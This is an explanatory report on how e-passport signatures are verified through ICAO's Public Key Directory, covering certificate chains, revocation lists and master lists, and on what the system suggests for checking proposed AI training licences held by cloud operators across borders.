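# The ICAO Public Key Directory for e-passports as a precedent for checking AI licences across borders

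## Electronic passports, digital signatures and proposed AI licences

Several proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would require a developer to obtain a government licence before training a very large AI system. If states issued such licences and signed them digitally, cloud operators, the companies that rent out computing power in data centres, could check them. No state issues such licences, so nobody can yet observe whether cloud operators would check them.

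States have long experience with a comparable document, the electronic passport (e-passport). Its chip stores the holder's details and photograph under the digital signature of the issuing state. Since 2007 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has run a directory that gives border authorities the data they need to verify those signatures. As with a proposed AI licence, one government signs the document and someone in another country has to decide whether to believe it. The comparison is limited because a border officer works for a state, whereas a cloud operator would be checking its own paying customers.

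### What the chip holds and what a signature proves

An e-passport's chip mostly repeats the printed data page. *Border Security* (2010), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, lists what the American chip holds: name, date and place of birth, gender, nationality, document number, expiry date and a facial image. The chip also holds security data, made up of hash values, a digital signature and a certificate. The passport office locks the chip after writing to it, as ICAO (2019) explained in a paper for its assembly, so a forger cannot simply edit a genuine one. But a forger can write false data to a new chip, and the security data are meant to expose this.

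A hash is a short string of fixed length that a one-way algorithm computes from a longer piece of data. The same data always give the same hash. Changing even one letter changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same hash as the first. The passport office sorts the chip's data into groups and stores a hash of each group. A border computer can recompute the hashes and compare them with the stored ones to detect damage or clumsy alteration. But because the algorithm is public, a forger can swap the photograph and compute a new hash to match, and this check will not detect the change.

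Digital signatures protect against that forger. The signer has a key pair, two mathematically linked values. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The passport office applies its private key to the hashes to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the hashes.

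A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the passport data hash to 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a forger alters the data so that they hash to 5, the old signature still yields 4, so the check fails. The forger needs the private key to make a new signature. It is easy to find in this example because 33 is 3 times 11, and the private key can be calculated from those two factors. Modern RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are far too large for anyone to factor by known methods on ordinary computers.

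All of this assumes that the checker has the right public key. GAO states two conditions for trusting a signature: the signer alone controls the private key, and the checker is sure that the public key belongs to the signer. The second condition is a problem at borders because the most convenient place to find the public key is on the chip being checked. The chip stores the key in a certificate, a small electronic file that links a public key to a named owner and is signed by a body that vouches for the link. In a passport, this file is called the document signer certificate.

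A forger can generate a new key pair, sign the false data with the new private key, and put a home-made certificate containing the new public key on the chip. The hashes then match the data, and the signature matches the public key, because the forger made all of them. GAO described this attack and found that American border computers were vulnerable to it in 2010 because they did not check where the certificate came from.

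To defeat the attack, the checker needs a certificate that did not come from the traveller. Each issuing state has a top-level certificate, called a country signing certificate, which checkers can use to verify all the state's document signer certificates. A border authority that has received a copy by a secure route can use it as a trust anchor, meaning a certificate it trusts because of how it arrived and not because of another certificate. The forger's home-made certificate then fails the check, because the forger does not have the state's private key. Without the trust anchor, a border authority gains very little from the chip's signature. ICAO accepts that an e-passport offers no more security than a passport without a chip if the border authority cannot validate it.

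A successful signature check proves only that the data have not changed since a particular state's passport office wrote them. An officer or a camera still has to compare the traveller with the photograph. If the passport office issued a genuine passport to someone using a false identity, the signature will still verify.

### ICAO and its directory

ICAO is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It publishes Doc 9303, the technical standard for machine-readable passports, which allows equipment in one country to read passport chips issued in another. It does not issue national passports or staff borders. Its Public Key Directory ("the directory") is a shared store where passport issuers upload their certificates and their revocation lists, which are signed lists of certificates that checkers must no longer trust. Border authorities download what other participants have uploaded. States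 and other issuers join voluntarily and pay fees. ICAO (2026) counted 110 participants in June 2026. A board of 15 participants governs the programme, which has since expanded to include data for identity cards, visas and health documents.

### The proposed licence

An AI training licence would be a signed permission from a recognised authority to carry out a specified large training run. The idea combines separate lines of work.

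One proposal for AI licences is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It would have national regulators license any training run that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Applicants would have to present plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a separate licence, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers. A data centre at exactly that capacity would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold, so the rules would cover many operators too small to host training runs for the most capable systems.

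The idea of a digitally signed AI licence comes from research on computer hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a cryptographic licence that an authority would grant to developers who had passed an audit. The licence could expire after a set time, so the authority could in effect revoke it by not renewing it. The authority could also approve a single named run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority give each chip a finite budget of operations, and identifies forged licences as a key risk. In these designs the hardware checks the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise proposes a chip that reads the licence, meters its own work and slows down or stops when it finds no valid licence.

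Manufacturers would have to build hardware of that kind into future chips. Cloud operators could start checks with the chips already in place, and *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that compute providers should have legal obligations as intermediaries in AI regulation.

Together, these ideas produce a procedure much like a border check. A developer applies to a regulator, which assesses the plan and signs a file stating who may train, how much computing power they may use and until when. The developer presents the file to a cloud operator, possibly in another country, when booking chips. The operator checks the signature against its own copy of the regulator's certificate and refuses the booking if the check fails. It also has to check that the licence matches the job, much as a border officer compares a face with a passport photograph, because a genuine licence for one training run does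 not cover another. A developer that trains in its own data centres, as Google does, would have no outside operator to show the licence to.

Digital signatures may add little to such licences within one country, because there would be few licences to check. ICAO put the number of e-passports in circulation at about a billion in 2019, whereas *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that only a few companies will be capable of frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. An operator could probably check so few licences by telephoning the regulator or looking at a public list. Signatures become more useful when licences arrive from many states and the operator cannot easily tell a real foreign regulator's letter from an imitation. Checking by telephone would still leave the main difficulty, which is that somebody at the operator has to make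 the call.

As of December 2026, AI licences of this kind remain a proposal. The closest US equivalent is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Congress has not passed. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as in effect a permit system under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is less specific. It proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new agency has set rules and procedures for reviewing models, and it gives cloud operators no role. Two other bills, introduced in July, cover transparency, outside evaluation, incident reports and the ability to shut systems down, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026).

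Britain has no AI licence either. In November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed controls on training among the gaps in the country's rules. A private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI would let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of becoming law.

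International calls for action have produced few commitments. On 23 September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council to have frontier AI licensed like other critical technologies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*. A day earlier, 21 countries and the European Commission had made a milder call for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

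The governance scholar Robert Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In an article published in Greek translation, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), he proposed an international standards body instead. According to a Bulgarian summary, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, ICAO is one of the models because it assesses whether governments regulate their industries properly and leaves them to inspect companies. The directory is a different part of ICAO's work. It supplies data for checking individual documents and does not assess how well a government regulates.

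### Signing, sharing and checking

A digital signature stops a forger only if the issuer signs the document, the certificates reach whoever has to check it, and the checker verifies the signature and acts on the result. Different people do these jobs. A passport office can start signing on its own when it buys the equipment to make e-passports. Sharing certificates takes arrangements with other states or with the directory, and staff to keep the collection up to date. Checking takes readers, software and a little time at every border desk, and much of the benefit goes to another state, the one whose passports are being forged.

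States began signing e-passports many years before they could fully check the signatures. By February 2009 the United States had issued more than 30 million e-passports, but its own border computers could not fully verify their signatures. A decade later more than 140 states and other bodies issued e-passports, while the directory had 66 participants. Those figures are an imperfect measure of how many states check signatures, because states can also exchange certificates directly, and a participant can upload its own certificates without ever using anyone else's. ICAO's standard makes electronic authentication mandatory, yet in September 2026 ICAO was still urging existing participants to make full use of the directory.

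AI licences could easily follow the same order, with regulators signing them before cloud operators can check them. A regulator that issues a handful of licences a year could sign them with cheap, ordinary equipment, and its government could truthfully say it had a licensing system. But no organisation is now responsible for delivering regulators' certificates to cloud operators around the world, and no operator has a routine for using them.

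The effect of an AI licence check would also depend heavily on what operators did when they could not complete it. Border officers who lack the right certificate can rely on the passport's printed page and admit the traveller, which engineers call failing open. Failing closed means refusing access when the check cannot be completed. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts a case in which an AI company failed closed. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from two of its systems. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both systems for everyone for 18 days.

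That is weak evidence about cloud operators, though, because Anthropic was responding to a direct order about its own products. An operator checking an unfamiliar foreign certificate would have a commercial reason to accept a customer with a large booking.

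## How a border reader verifies a passport chip

A border reader combines a scanner for the printed page, a short-range radio for the chip and software that checks the data. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 11* (2015) sets out the procedure the software should follow, command by command. The eighth edition of the standard, which begins with *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 1*, keeps the same steps in the same order.

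### Opening the chip

The chip has no battery, so it takes its power from the reader's radio field, over a distance that GAO put at up to about 10 centimetres. It can only answer commands. Radio still brings two risks that a printed page does not have. Someone could read the chip while the passport is closed in its owner's pocket, and someone several metres away could listen in while a border officer reads it.

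To prevent both, ICAO describes an access check that uses information printed inside the passport. The reader scans the machine-readable zone, the rows of letters, digits and chevrons at the bottom of the data page, and computes a key from the document number, date of birth and expiry date. If the scanner cannot read the print, the officer can type in the details. The chip sends its data only after the reader proves it has the key, and from then on the chip and reader encrypt their messages.

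This lock has two versions. The older one, Basic Access Control, bases its encryption entirely on the printed details, so an eavesdropper who had recorded an exchange could later try likely birth dates and document numbers until a combination worked. The newer one, PACE, adds fresh random keys for each reading, which makes such a recording useless. ICAO only recommended a lock in 2015, but the eighth edition of its passport standard requires every e-passport to have at least one of the two.

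The lock protects the holder's privacy but doesn't show that the passport is genuine, because a forger who prints a data page can also program a chip to open with the details on that page.

### The signature check in order

The chip stores its contents in numbered data groups. Group 1 repeats the machine-readable zone and group 2 holds the photograph. A separate file, the document security object, contains the hashes, the state's signature and the document signer certificate. ICAO gives the reader five steps:

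1. Read the security object from the chip.
2. Check the document signer certificate against a trust anchor, normally the issuing state's country signing certificate, and look for it on that state's revocation list.
3. Take the public key from the document signer certificate and use it to verify the signature on the list of hashes.
4. Read the data groups that the inspection requires.
5. Hash each of them and compare the result with its entry in the list.

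The certificate check comes first because every later check depends on it. Software that computes the hashes first will get the same result, as long as it completes every step. But if it never hashes a data group, that group remains unverified, even if the signature is valid.

ICAO lists some further comparisons as best practice. One is to compare the country code in the certificates with the code on the chip and on the printed page. A reader at an international airport needs trust anchors for many states. If a corrupt official in one of those states signs a chip that describes its bearer as a citizen of another, the signature is valid and the certificate leads back to a trust anchor, so the chip passes all five steps. Without the country code comparison, a forger could get a passport of any nationality by corrupting the least careful passport office among all the states that the reader trusts.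 ICAO also recommends checking that the passport's issue date falls within the period in which the signer could use its private key.

If the chip passes, the officer has a reliable record of what the issuing state wrote, but still has to connect it with the booklet and the person. Comparing group 1 with the printed zone shows whether somebody has altered the printed details or moved a genuine chip into a different booklet, though ICAO leaves this check optional. The officer then compares the traveller with the chip's photograph on a screen, or a face-matching camera makes the comparison.

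### The chain of certificates

Only the second step needs outside information. Under ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 12* (2015), each state runs a single country signing authority, which directly signs the certificates of the state's document signers. The reader therefore has one certificate to verify, the one on the chip, and needs one trust anchor to verify it. This is much simpler than the arrangement for secure websites, where a browser may follow a chain of several certificates ending at any of a large number of certificate authorities.

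A border authority needs a separate trust anchor for every state whose passports it wants to verify, because neither ICAO nor any other international body signs a master certificate from which a checker could derive the others. The authority obtains these anchors directly from other states or through lists such as those in the directory, and must confirm for itself that each one is authentic.

A border authority also needs more than one country signing certificate per state, because states replace their signing keys regularly. ICAO recommends that a document signer use its private key for at most three months. The matching certificate has to stay valid until the last passport signed with that key expires, which means a little over ten years for ten-year passports. The country signing authority uses its private key for three to five years, and its certificate has to outlast every document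 signer certificate it covers, so it must be valid for 13 to 15 years. A border authority checking ten-year passports from one state could therefore need three to five of that state's country signing certificates at once. A state that used one document signer at a time would go through about 40 of them in ten years, but the border authority does not have to collect their certificates in advance because they are stored on the passport chips.

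Using each signer's key for only a short time limits the damage if someone steals it. A state that issues a million passports a year, with one signer at a time, signs about 250,000 with each key. ICAO suggests that large issuers run several signers at once, so that fewer passports depend on each key. Replacing the country signing key more often would also limit the damage from a theft, but every other state would have to install a new certificate each time.

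When a state replaces its country signing key, it must warn other states 90 days ahead. It also issues a link certificate, in which the old key signs the new one. A border authority that trusts the old key can then accept the new one without telephoning to confirm it.

### Revocation lists

Sometimes a state has to withdraw a certificate before it expires, usually because it believes someone has stolen or misused the private key. It announces this in its revocation list, which it signs with its current country signing key so that nobody else can alter or forge the list. ICAO requires a new list at least every 90 days, even when there is nothing to add, so that a border authority can notice if it has missed one. After a revocation, the state has 48 hours to distribute the updated list. ICAO asks receiving states to try to get lists to all their border posts within another 48 hours, but accepts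 that remote posts may take longer. If both states meet those targets, it can still take about four days after the revocation for every reader to detect it, in addition to the time it took to discover the theft.

A revocation list covers certificates, not individual passports. If a traveller loses a passport, the signature on its chip stays valid, so border officers have to check separate databases of lost and stolen documents.

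The country signing certificate, at the top of the chain, is the hardest part to repair. ICAO calls revoking one "both extreme and difficult", since it invalidates every certificate signed with its key. The state may have to sign the revocation notice with the compromised key, because other states have no other key to verify it with. It then has to create a new country signing certificate and persuade every other state, one by one, that it is authentic.

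### An invented passport

An example with small numbers shows which step catches which fraud. The imaginary state of Arcadia issues a passport to Elena Maro in March 2024. Suppose her details hash to 1, her photograph hashes to 3, and the hash of any list is the sum of its entries. (This would be useless as a real hash, because many different lists have the same sum.) The list of hashes then hashes to 4. Arcadia's document signer uses the toy RSA key from earlier, with public key 33 and 3 and private key 7, so its signature is again 16.

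The document signer certificate contains the public key (33, 3), which hashes to 36. Arcadia's country signing authority has its own public key, (55, 3), and private key, 27. To sign the certificate, the authority raises 36 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 31, as the signature.

When Maro arrives in another country, the reader there already has 55 and 3 stored as a trust anchor for Arcadia. It cubes the certificate's signature, 31, to get 29,791. Dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 36, which matches the certificate, so the signer's key, 33 and 3, is Arcadian. The signer is not on Arcadia's revocation list. The reader then cubes the passport's signature, 16, to get 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which matches the passport's list of hashes. Finally, the reader hashes the details and the photograph, gets 1 and 3, and finds the same numbers in that list.

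Suppose a thief steals the passport and wants to replace the photograph with one that hashes to 8. Arcadia locked the original chip after writing to it, so the thief has to program a new one. If the thief changes only the photograph, the hash comparison fails because the reader computes an 8 and the list contains a 3. If the thief also changes the list to match, the list's hash becomes 9, but the old signature still yields 4, so the signature check fails.

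The thief's next attempt is to sign the new list with a home-made key. Suppose the public key is 46 and 3, and the private key is 15. The thief's signature on 9 is 29, which verifies because 29 cubed is 24,389, which leaves 9 when divided by 46. The thief puts a certificate containing 46 and 3 on the chip and names Arcadia as the owner. The photograph, hashes, signature and public key on this chip all agree. But the new certificate hashes to 49, and the thief has no signature from Arcadia for it. Copying the 31 from the genuine certificate does not help, because it yields 36, not 49. The certificate therefore fails against the trust anchor, which is the first problem the reader would detect in ICAO's order of work.

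A more capable criminal might steal the document signer's private key. The criminal could then sign any data and store it on a chip with Arcadia's genuine certificate, and every calculation the reader makes would succeed. The reader can detect such a chip only through the revocation list, and only after Arcadia has discovered the theft and the reader has received the new list.

Revoking the certificate also affects Maro. Her passport is genuine, but it depends on that certificate, as does every other passport Arcadia signed with the same key. Inspectors cannot use the issue date to tell these passports from forgeries, because someone with the stolen key can write any date on the chip. A border authority that turned away everyone whose passport depends on a revoked certificate would strand many people who had done nothing wrong.

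Electronic verification fails if a certificate has been revoked, the certificate chain is broken or a signature is invalid. ICAO does not treat such a failure as proof of a bad passport, and lets the receiving state rely on the passport's other security features instead. ICAO says a passport is still valid even if its chip does not work at all, but warns that someone may have disabled the chip deliberately, and advises states to inspect the document and its holder more strictly.

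That advice matters because disabling a chip is far easier than forging a signature. If officers accept passports with dead chips, a forger can disable the chip and forge only the printed document. The rule leaves each state to decide whether to accept a passport when its chip doesn't work.

### The shortened check

A reader without trust anchors can still carry out most of the procedure, as American border computers did in 2010. It takes the document signer certificate from the chip, treats it as genuine, uses it to verify the signature and compares the hashes.

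Given the chip with the home-made key, this reader would cube 29, divide by 46, get a remainder of 9 and report a valid signature. The report would be correct, because whoever has the private key matching that certificate did sign the data, and nobody has changed the data since. But the signer could be anybody, so the result is no evidence that Arcadia issued the passport. Relying on it would be like checking a job applicant's reference by calling the phone number printed on it.

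The shortened check can still detect a damaged chip, or altered data if the forger has left the original certificate in place. But a forger who understands the system will also replace the certificate, which takes no secret knowledge.

The flaw is easy to overlook because honest travellers' passports pass both the shortened check and the full one, so an officer can use a reader for years without any sign of a problem. Counts of chips read, or even of signatures verified, are also hard to interpret unless they include whether the reader had the right trust anchors. A cloud operator could make the same mistake with an AI training licence by relying on software that reports a valid signature when the developer supplied both the licence and the certificate used to check it.

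### What a full check leaves open

Even with every certificate in place, the signature check does not prevent someone from making an exact copy of a chip, as ICAO states. The signature covers the data, so it remains valid when both are copied to another chip. The copy would contain the original holder's name and photograph, so it would mainly be useful to someone who looks like that person, and its user would also need a convincing printed booklet to match.

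States can prevent this by giving each chip a secret that never leaves it. ICAO's active authentication method gives each chip its own key pair. The public key is stored in data group 15, where the state's signature protects it, and the private key is stored in memory that readers cannot access. The reader sends a new random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the reader verifies the signature with the public key. A copy of the chip's readable data would lack the private key, so it could not sign the new number. Replaying an earlier signature would also fail, because that signature was made for a different number.

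Chip authentication achieves the same result with a different technique, Diffie-Hellman key agreement. The chip and the reader each combine their own private key with the other's public key and arrive at the same secret number, which they never transmit. In an example with small numbers, each side raises 5 to the power of its private key, divides by 23 and sends the remainder as its public key. The chip's private key is 3, so its public key is 10. The reader generates 7 as its private key for this session and sends 17. The chip cubes 17 and divides by 23, which leaves 14. The reader raises 10 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and also gets 14. They use this number to encrypt the rest of the exchange. A copied chip that lacks the private key cannot work out the secret number, so the reader cannot decrypt its messages.

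The second method, chip authentication, is better for privacy. In active authentication, the chip signs whatever number it receives, so a reader could send a number that encodes a time and place and keep the signature as evidence that the passport was there. A record of chip authentication would not convince a third party, because the reader could have produced all of it alone.

Both methods rely on the ordinary signature check. If the reader did not first verify the state's signature on the chip's public key, a forger could put a new key pair on a fake chip, and the chip would answer every challenge correctly. ICAO lets the issuing state decide whether to put either method on the chip, and lets the receiving state decide whether its readers use it.

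Copying would be a greater problem for AI licences, because a licence would be a file with no chip to protect it. A regulator could borrow the idea behind active authentication by including the developer's own public key in the signed licence. The cloud operator would then ask the developer to sign a fresh random number before accepting the booking. That would stop a stranger from using a stolen licence file, but it would not stop a licensed developer from signing on someone else's behalf.

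The cryptographic checks do not detect an impostor who carries someone else's unaltered passport, since the chip, the booklet and the signatures are all genuine. The chip does help the officer compare the traveller's face with the photograph, because the state signed the photograph and the impostor cannot have replaced it. But the comparison may still be hard if the passport belongs to a sibling or someone else who looks very similar.

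A passport that the state issued on the basis of false papers, such as another person's birth certificate, is even harder to detect, because the photograph also matches. GAO listed sound procedures for examining applications, well-designed documents and proper inspection among the things passport security depends on. No foreign reader can make up for a failure in examining the application. The same would be true of an AI licence that a regulator granted because a developer had misdescribed its plans.

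### Preparing for quantum computers

The owner of a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a state's private signing key from the public key it distributes worldwide, and then make passports that pass the full check. ICAO's *Quantum Safe Mechanisms for the Document Issuing PKI and Passive Authentication* (2025) ranks this as the most serious quantum threat to e-passports. It suggests preparing for such a machine to arrive between about 2035 and 2045, but notes that many earlier forecasts were wrong. Passports last up to ten years, so some of those issued now will still be in use in 2036. Using quantum-safe signatures on new passports would not end the danger by itself, because a forger could break an old key and backdate a passport for as long as readers trust the old country signing certificates.

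By May 2026 ICAO was working on quantum-resistant signatures for Doc 9303 but had not decided how states would switch to them. Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, listed three possibilities: separate old and new certificate systems side by side, two systems linked by certificates that combine both kinds of signature, or a new system alone. ICAO planned to survey states about the next steps. In the meantime, states could double the length of their keys or issue passports that expire sooner. Longer keys would help only for a limited time since, by estimates ICAO collected, doubling the length of an RSA key only about doubles the number of error-free quantum bits needed to break it.

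## How states share their signing certificates

Border authorities have to collect a separate country signing certificate from every issuing state because no higher authority in the passport system vouches for them all. Hornek describes a framework that sovereign states manage, with "no single root", meaning that no single certificate sits at the top of the signing hierarchy.

### Why there is no world root

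Under a world root, an international body would sign every state's country signing certificate, and a border reader could verify any passport starting from that body's certificate alone. But anyone who held or stole the body's private key could certify a false signing key in any state's name and use it to make passports that pass the full check. Under the present design, a stolen country signing key endangers only one state's passports, provided that readers compare the country codes.

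ICAO's rules do not allow a state to place its country signing certificate beneath any other authority. The state signs the certificate with the matching private key. The rule applies even within a country. Some states require a central national authority to approve all official certificates. That authority may add its own signature to a copy of the country signing certificate, but the state does not send that copy abroad.

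Anyone can make a self-signed certificate with Arcadia's name on it, so a border authority has to confirm the file by a separate route in case someone has swapped it. The certificate is public, and ICAO allows states to post theirs online. The authority might download the certificate from Arcadia's website, compute the file's hash (often called a thumbprint) and compare it with a printed hash that Arcadia sent by diplomatic mail.

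### The arithmetic of exchange in pairs

If each of n states sends its data to each of the others, there are n(n−1) transfers, or 56 for 8 states and 36,290 for 191. In 2017, DerMarkar used these figures in *ICAO Public Key Directory (PKD)* to persuade states to join the directory. Each state in the directory needs only two exchanges, one to upload its own data and one to download everyone else's, which makes 16 exchanges for 8 states and 382 for 191.

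DerMarkar was counting transfers of document signer certificates and revocation lists, but the formula also works for country signing certificates, which are transferred less often. If 191 states each issued a new revocation list every 90 days, they would make about 145,000 transfers of lists a year. Each state needs a new country signing certificate only every three to five years, so these would add roughly 7,000 to 12,000 transfers a year.

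The figure of 36,290 is somewhat too high, because not every state issues e-passports. ICAO (2022) put the number that did at more than 145. If 145 states issue them and 191 check them, the figure falls to 145 × 190, or 27,550. A state can also post its revocation list on a website for foreign computers to fetch automatically, instead of sending out 190 copies. Confirming a state's first certificate takes the most work, because it requires people on both sides who know whom to call.

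AI training licences would need fewer certificate transfers, because most of the organisations checking licences would not issue them. If 20 states issued licences and 30 cloud operators checked them, for example, there would be 600 transfers (20 × 30). That is few enough to manage without a directory, though each operator would still need someone to confirm 20 foreign certificates and keep them up to date.

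### One certificate's route through the directory

If Arcadia joins the directory, it has to get its country signing certificate to ICAO by what ICAO calls "strictly secure diplomatic means". An official can deliver it by hand, or Arcadia can send it by diplomatic pouch. Arcadia can also email it if ICAO confirms the file by another route.

The next step is the import ceremony. As DerMarkar describes it, Arcadia first runs the certificate through a test website that checks its format. It then sends ICAO the certificate, the certificate's thumbprint, and the passport number and identity details of its representative. On an agreed date, the representative meets ICAO's security officers in Montreal, and the certificate is loaded in their presence into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys and certificates. Both sides sign a record of the import.

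Some ceremonies don't involve a trip to Montreal. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), representatives delivered certificates in person at 13 of the 24 ceremonies in 2025. When Arcadia later replaces its key, it can send ICAO a link certificate instead.

Arcadia can now upload its document signer certificates and revocation lists. Under ICAO's 2015 standard, uploads go into a separate part of the directory that other states do not read. Software uses the certificate from the ceremony to verify Arcadia's signature on each file, and checks the format before publishing the file for download. Someone who stole only Arcadia's login could not publish a false document signer certificate, because they would also need Arcadia's private key.

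The format rules are strict. The country code must be in capitals, the serial number must be positive and no longer than 20 bytes, and the expiry time must include seconds. Software in many countries has to read these files, and a program may reject a genuine certificate if its format is unexpected.

The directory cannot refuse every irregular certificate, because some belong to valid passports already in use, and the issuing state cannot correct the copy on a locked chip. Until 2021 the directory kept such certificates in a separate branch, so that each border authority could decide whether to use them. It then stopped adding to that branch because, ICAO explains, the directory is not a regulator that approves certificates. Some files uploaded to the main branch since then may deviate slightly from the standard. ICAO tells participants about faults so that they can avoid them in future certificates.

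Other participants download Arcadia's files into their own national systems, which supply the border readers. A reader can then use a local copy instead of contacting the directory about each traveller. The directory contains no personal data. ICAO makes each receiving state responsible for getting the files from its national system to its readers, so a state could download new data every day while its airports still use old revocation lists.

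A common objection to joining was that most document signer certificates are already on the chips. DerMarkar replied that a border authority can use the directory to verify those certificates before the traveller arrives, and can also get revocation lists. Verifying early saves a little time at the desk, but the revocation lists are a better reason to join, because a border officer cannot tell from a certificate written to a chip in 2024 that Arcadia revoked it in 2026.

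### Master lists

For its first 13 years the directory did not publish the country signing certificates that participants deposited with it. Draft regulations from 2005 defined it as a store of document signer certificates and revocation lists. The directory kept the deposited certificates in its security module and used them only to verify uploads. DerMarkar instructed new participants to send their country signing certificate to ICAO and to every other participant. The signature check depends on this certificate most, yet it was the only kind that participants still had to exchange in pairs. The directory then had 58 participants, so a complete exchange took 3,306 transfers, 57 by each participant.

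States reduced the problem with master lists. A state collects country signing certificates from others, confirms each one and puts those it trusts into a single file. It signs the file with a special master list key, which its country signing authority has certified. It can then upload the list to the directory, where others who trust that state can download it. A border authority that has already carefully confirmed that state's country signing certificate can use it to verify the whole list, and so obtain dozens of certificates without confirming each one separately.

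This convenience makes the user depend on how carefully the publisher confirmed each entry. Suppose someone tricks a publisher into listing a false certificate for Arcadia beside the genuine one. Forged passports would then verify against the false certificate, and officers would notice nothing wrong because genuine Arcadian passports would still verify against the genuine one. Comparing several publishers' lists could expose the extra certificate, as long as the publishers had not copied it from one another.

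ICAO published its own master list in March 2020. ICAO's *Master List Policy and Procedure* (2020) allows only certificates in the directory's security module onto the list, and ICAO must have received each one directly from the participant or verified it through link certificates. Fang Liu, then ICAO's secretary general, said at the launch that member states had personally delivered every certificate, according to PortCalls' *ICAO publishes new master list of e-passport authentication certificates*. ICAO (2026) dates the sharing of trust anchors to 2021, but news reports from March 2020 and two other ICAO documents support the earlier date.

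The list has more than doubled. It began with 251 certificates, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes master list of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication*. It held 536 from 95 issuers at the end of 2025, and 597 by 24 September 2026. At the end of 2025, each issuer had between five and six certificates on average, because the list includes older certificates still in use as well as link certificates.

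The ICAO list can include signing certificates only from participants in the Public Key Directory. The directory had 107 participants at the end of 2025, and some of them were missing from the list. A new participant has up to 15 months to deposit its certificate and start using the system. If more than 145 states issue e-passports, the list lacked certificates from at least 50 of them. A border authority has to get those certificates from the states themselves or from somebody else's list.

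Verifying the list, like verifying a passport, requires a certificate the user can trust. ICAO signs the list with a key certified by the United Nations, which has a country signing certificate because it issues its own travel document, the laissez-passer. The standard requires the list to include the UN certificate, but a forger could substitute a false one, so careful users should get the certificate separately. ICAO supplies it to states on request.

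ICAO's website describes the listed certificates as "trusted by ICAO" because they came through diplomatic channels. Under its policy, however, by signing the list ICAO asserts only that it took due care in compiling it, not that the certificates are trusted. ICAO is probably vouching for where each certificate came from and leaving users to decide whether to rely on it. Knowing the origin is not enough to decide, because a genuine certificate may belong to a state that guards its private keys badly.

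### Choosing between the routes

National master lists, such as the one Germany publishes, can cover states that the ICAO list cannot. A government may have obtained a certificate through its embassy in a country that has never joined the directory, and it can include that certificate in its own list. But participants do not have to publish a list, include any particular state or update the list by a given date. A user of Germany's list depends on Germany's contacts with other states and its decisions about which ones to trust.

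The ICAO list follows a published procedure, but it can be slow. ICAO issues a new version about every three months. The September 2026 version came out 71 days after the previous one, which was issued on 15 July. A state that replaces its country signing key has to wait only two days before using the new one, so a border authority that relied on the ICAO list alone could go more than two months without a certificate it needed to check some new passports. Sending the certificate directly avoids that delay, and ICAO still treats direct exchange as the main route for country signing certificates and master lists as the secondary one.

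DerMarkar, who was promoting the directory, called direct exchange cumbersome, slow and a possible security risk. Its safety depends on how the certificate is delivered. ICAO gives an example of a passport office that grades foreign certificates before passing them to its border authority. The office grades a certificate green if a link certificate connects it to an earlier one, or if known people handed it over at a trusted diplomatic source such as an embassy. A combination of weaker evidence is also enough for a green grade, such as personal delivery at a directory meeting and a matching entry in several published master lists.

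A certificate is amber if it arrived by a known route but there is nothing to compare it against. The border authority receives it with a warning and monitors how it performs. If it verifies new passports from the issuing state, the passport office may raise it to green. This is useful evidence because most travellers carry genuine passports, and a false certificate would fail to verify nearly all of those passports. The authority has to monitor each certificate separately, because a genuine certificate's successes could otherwise hide a false one that never verifies an ordinary traveller's passport.

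The office rates a certificate red if it downloaded the certificate from a public website and cannot confirm it any other way. It normally tells the border authority that the certificate exists but does not supply it. A careful foreign government may therefore not use a state's certificate even though the state has published it.

### Who runs the directory

ICAO's governing council approved the directory in 2005 on the basis that users would cover its costs. Participants join under a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how they share the costs and who makes decisions. They nominate the board's 15 members, and the council appoints them. A smaller executive body of the chair, the vice-chair and three other members meets at least twice a year and supervises the company that runs the system.

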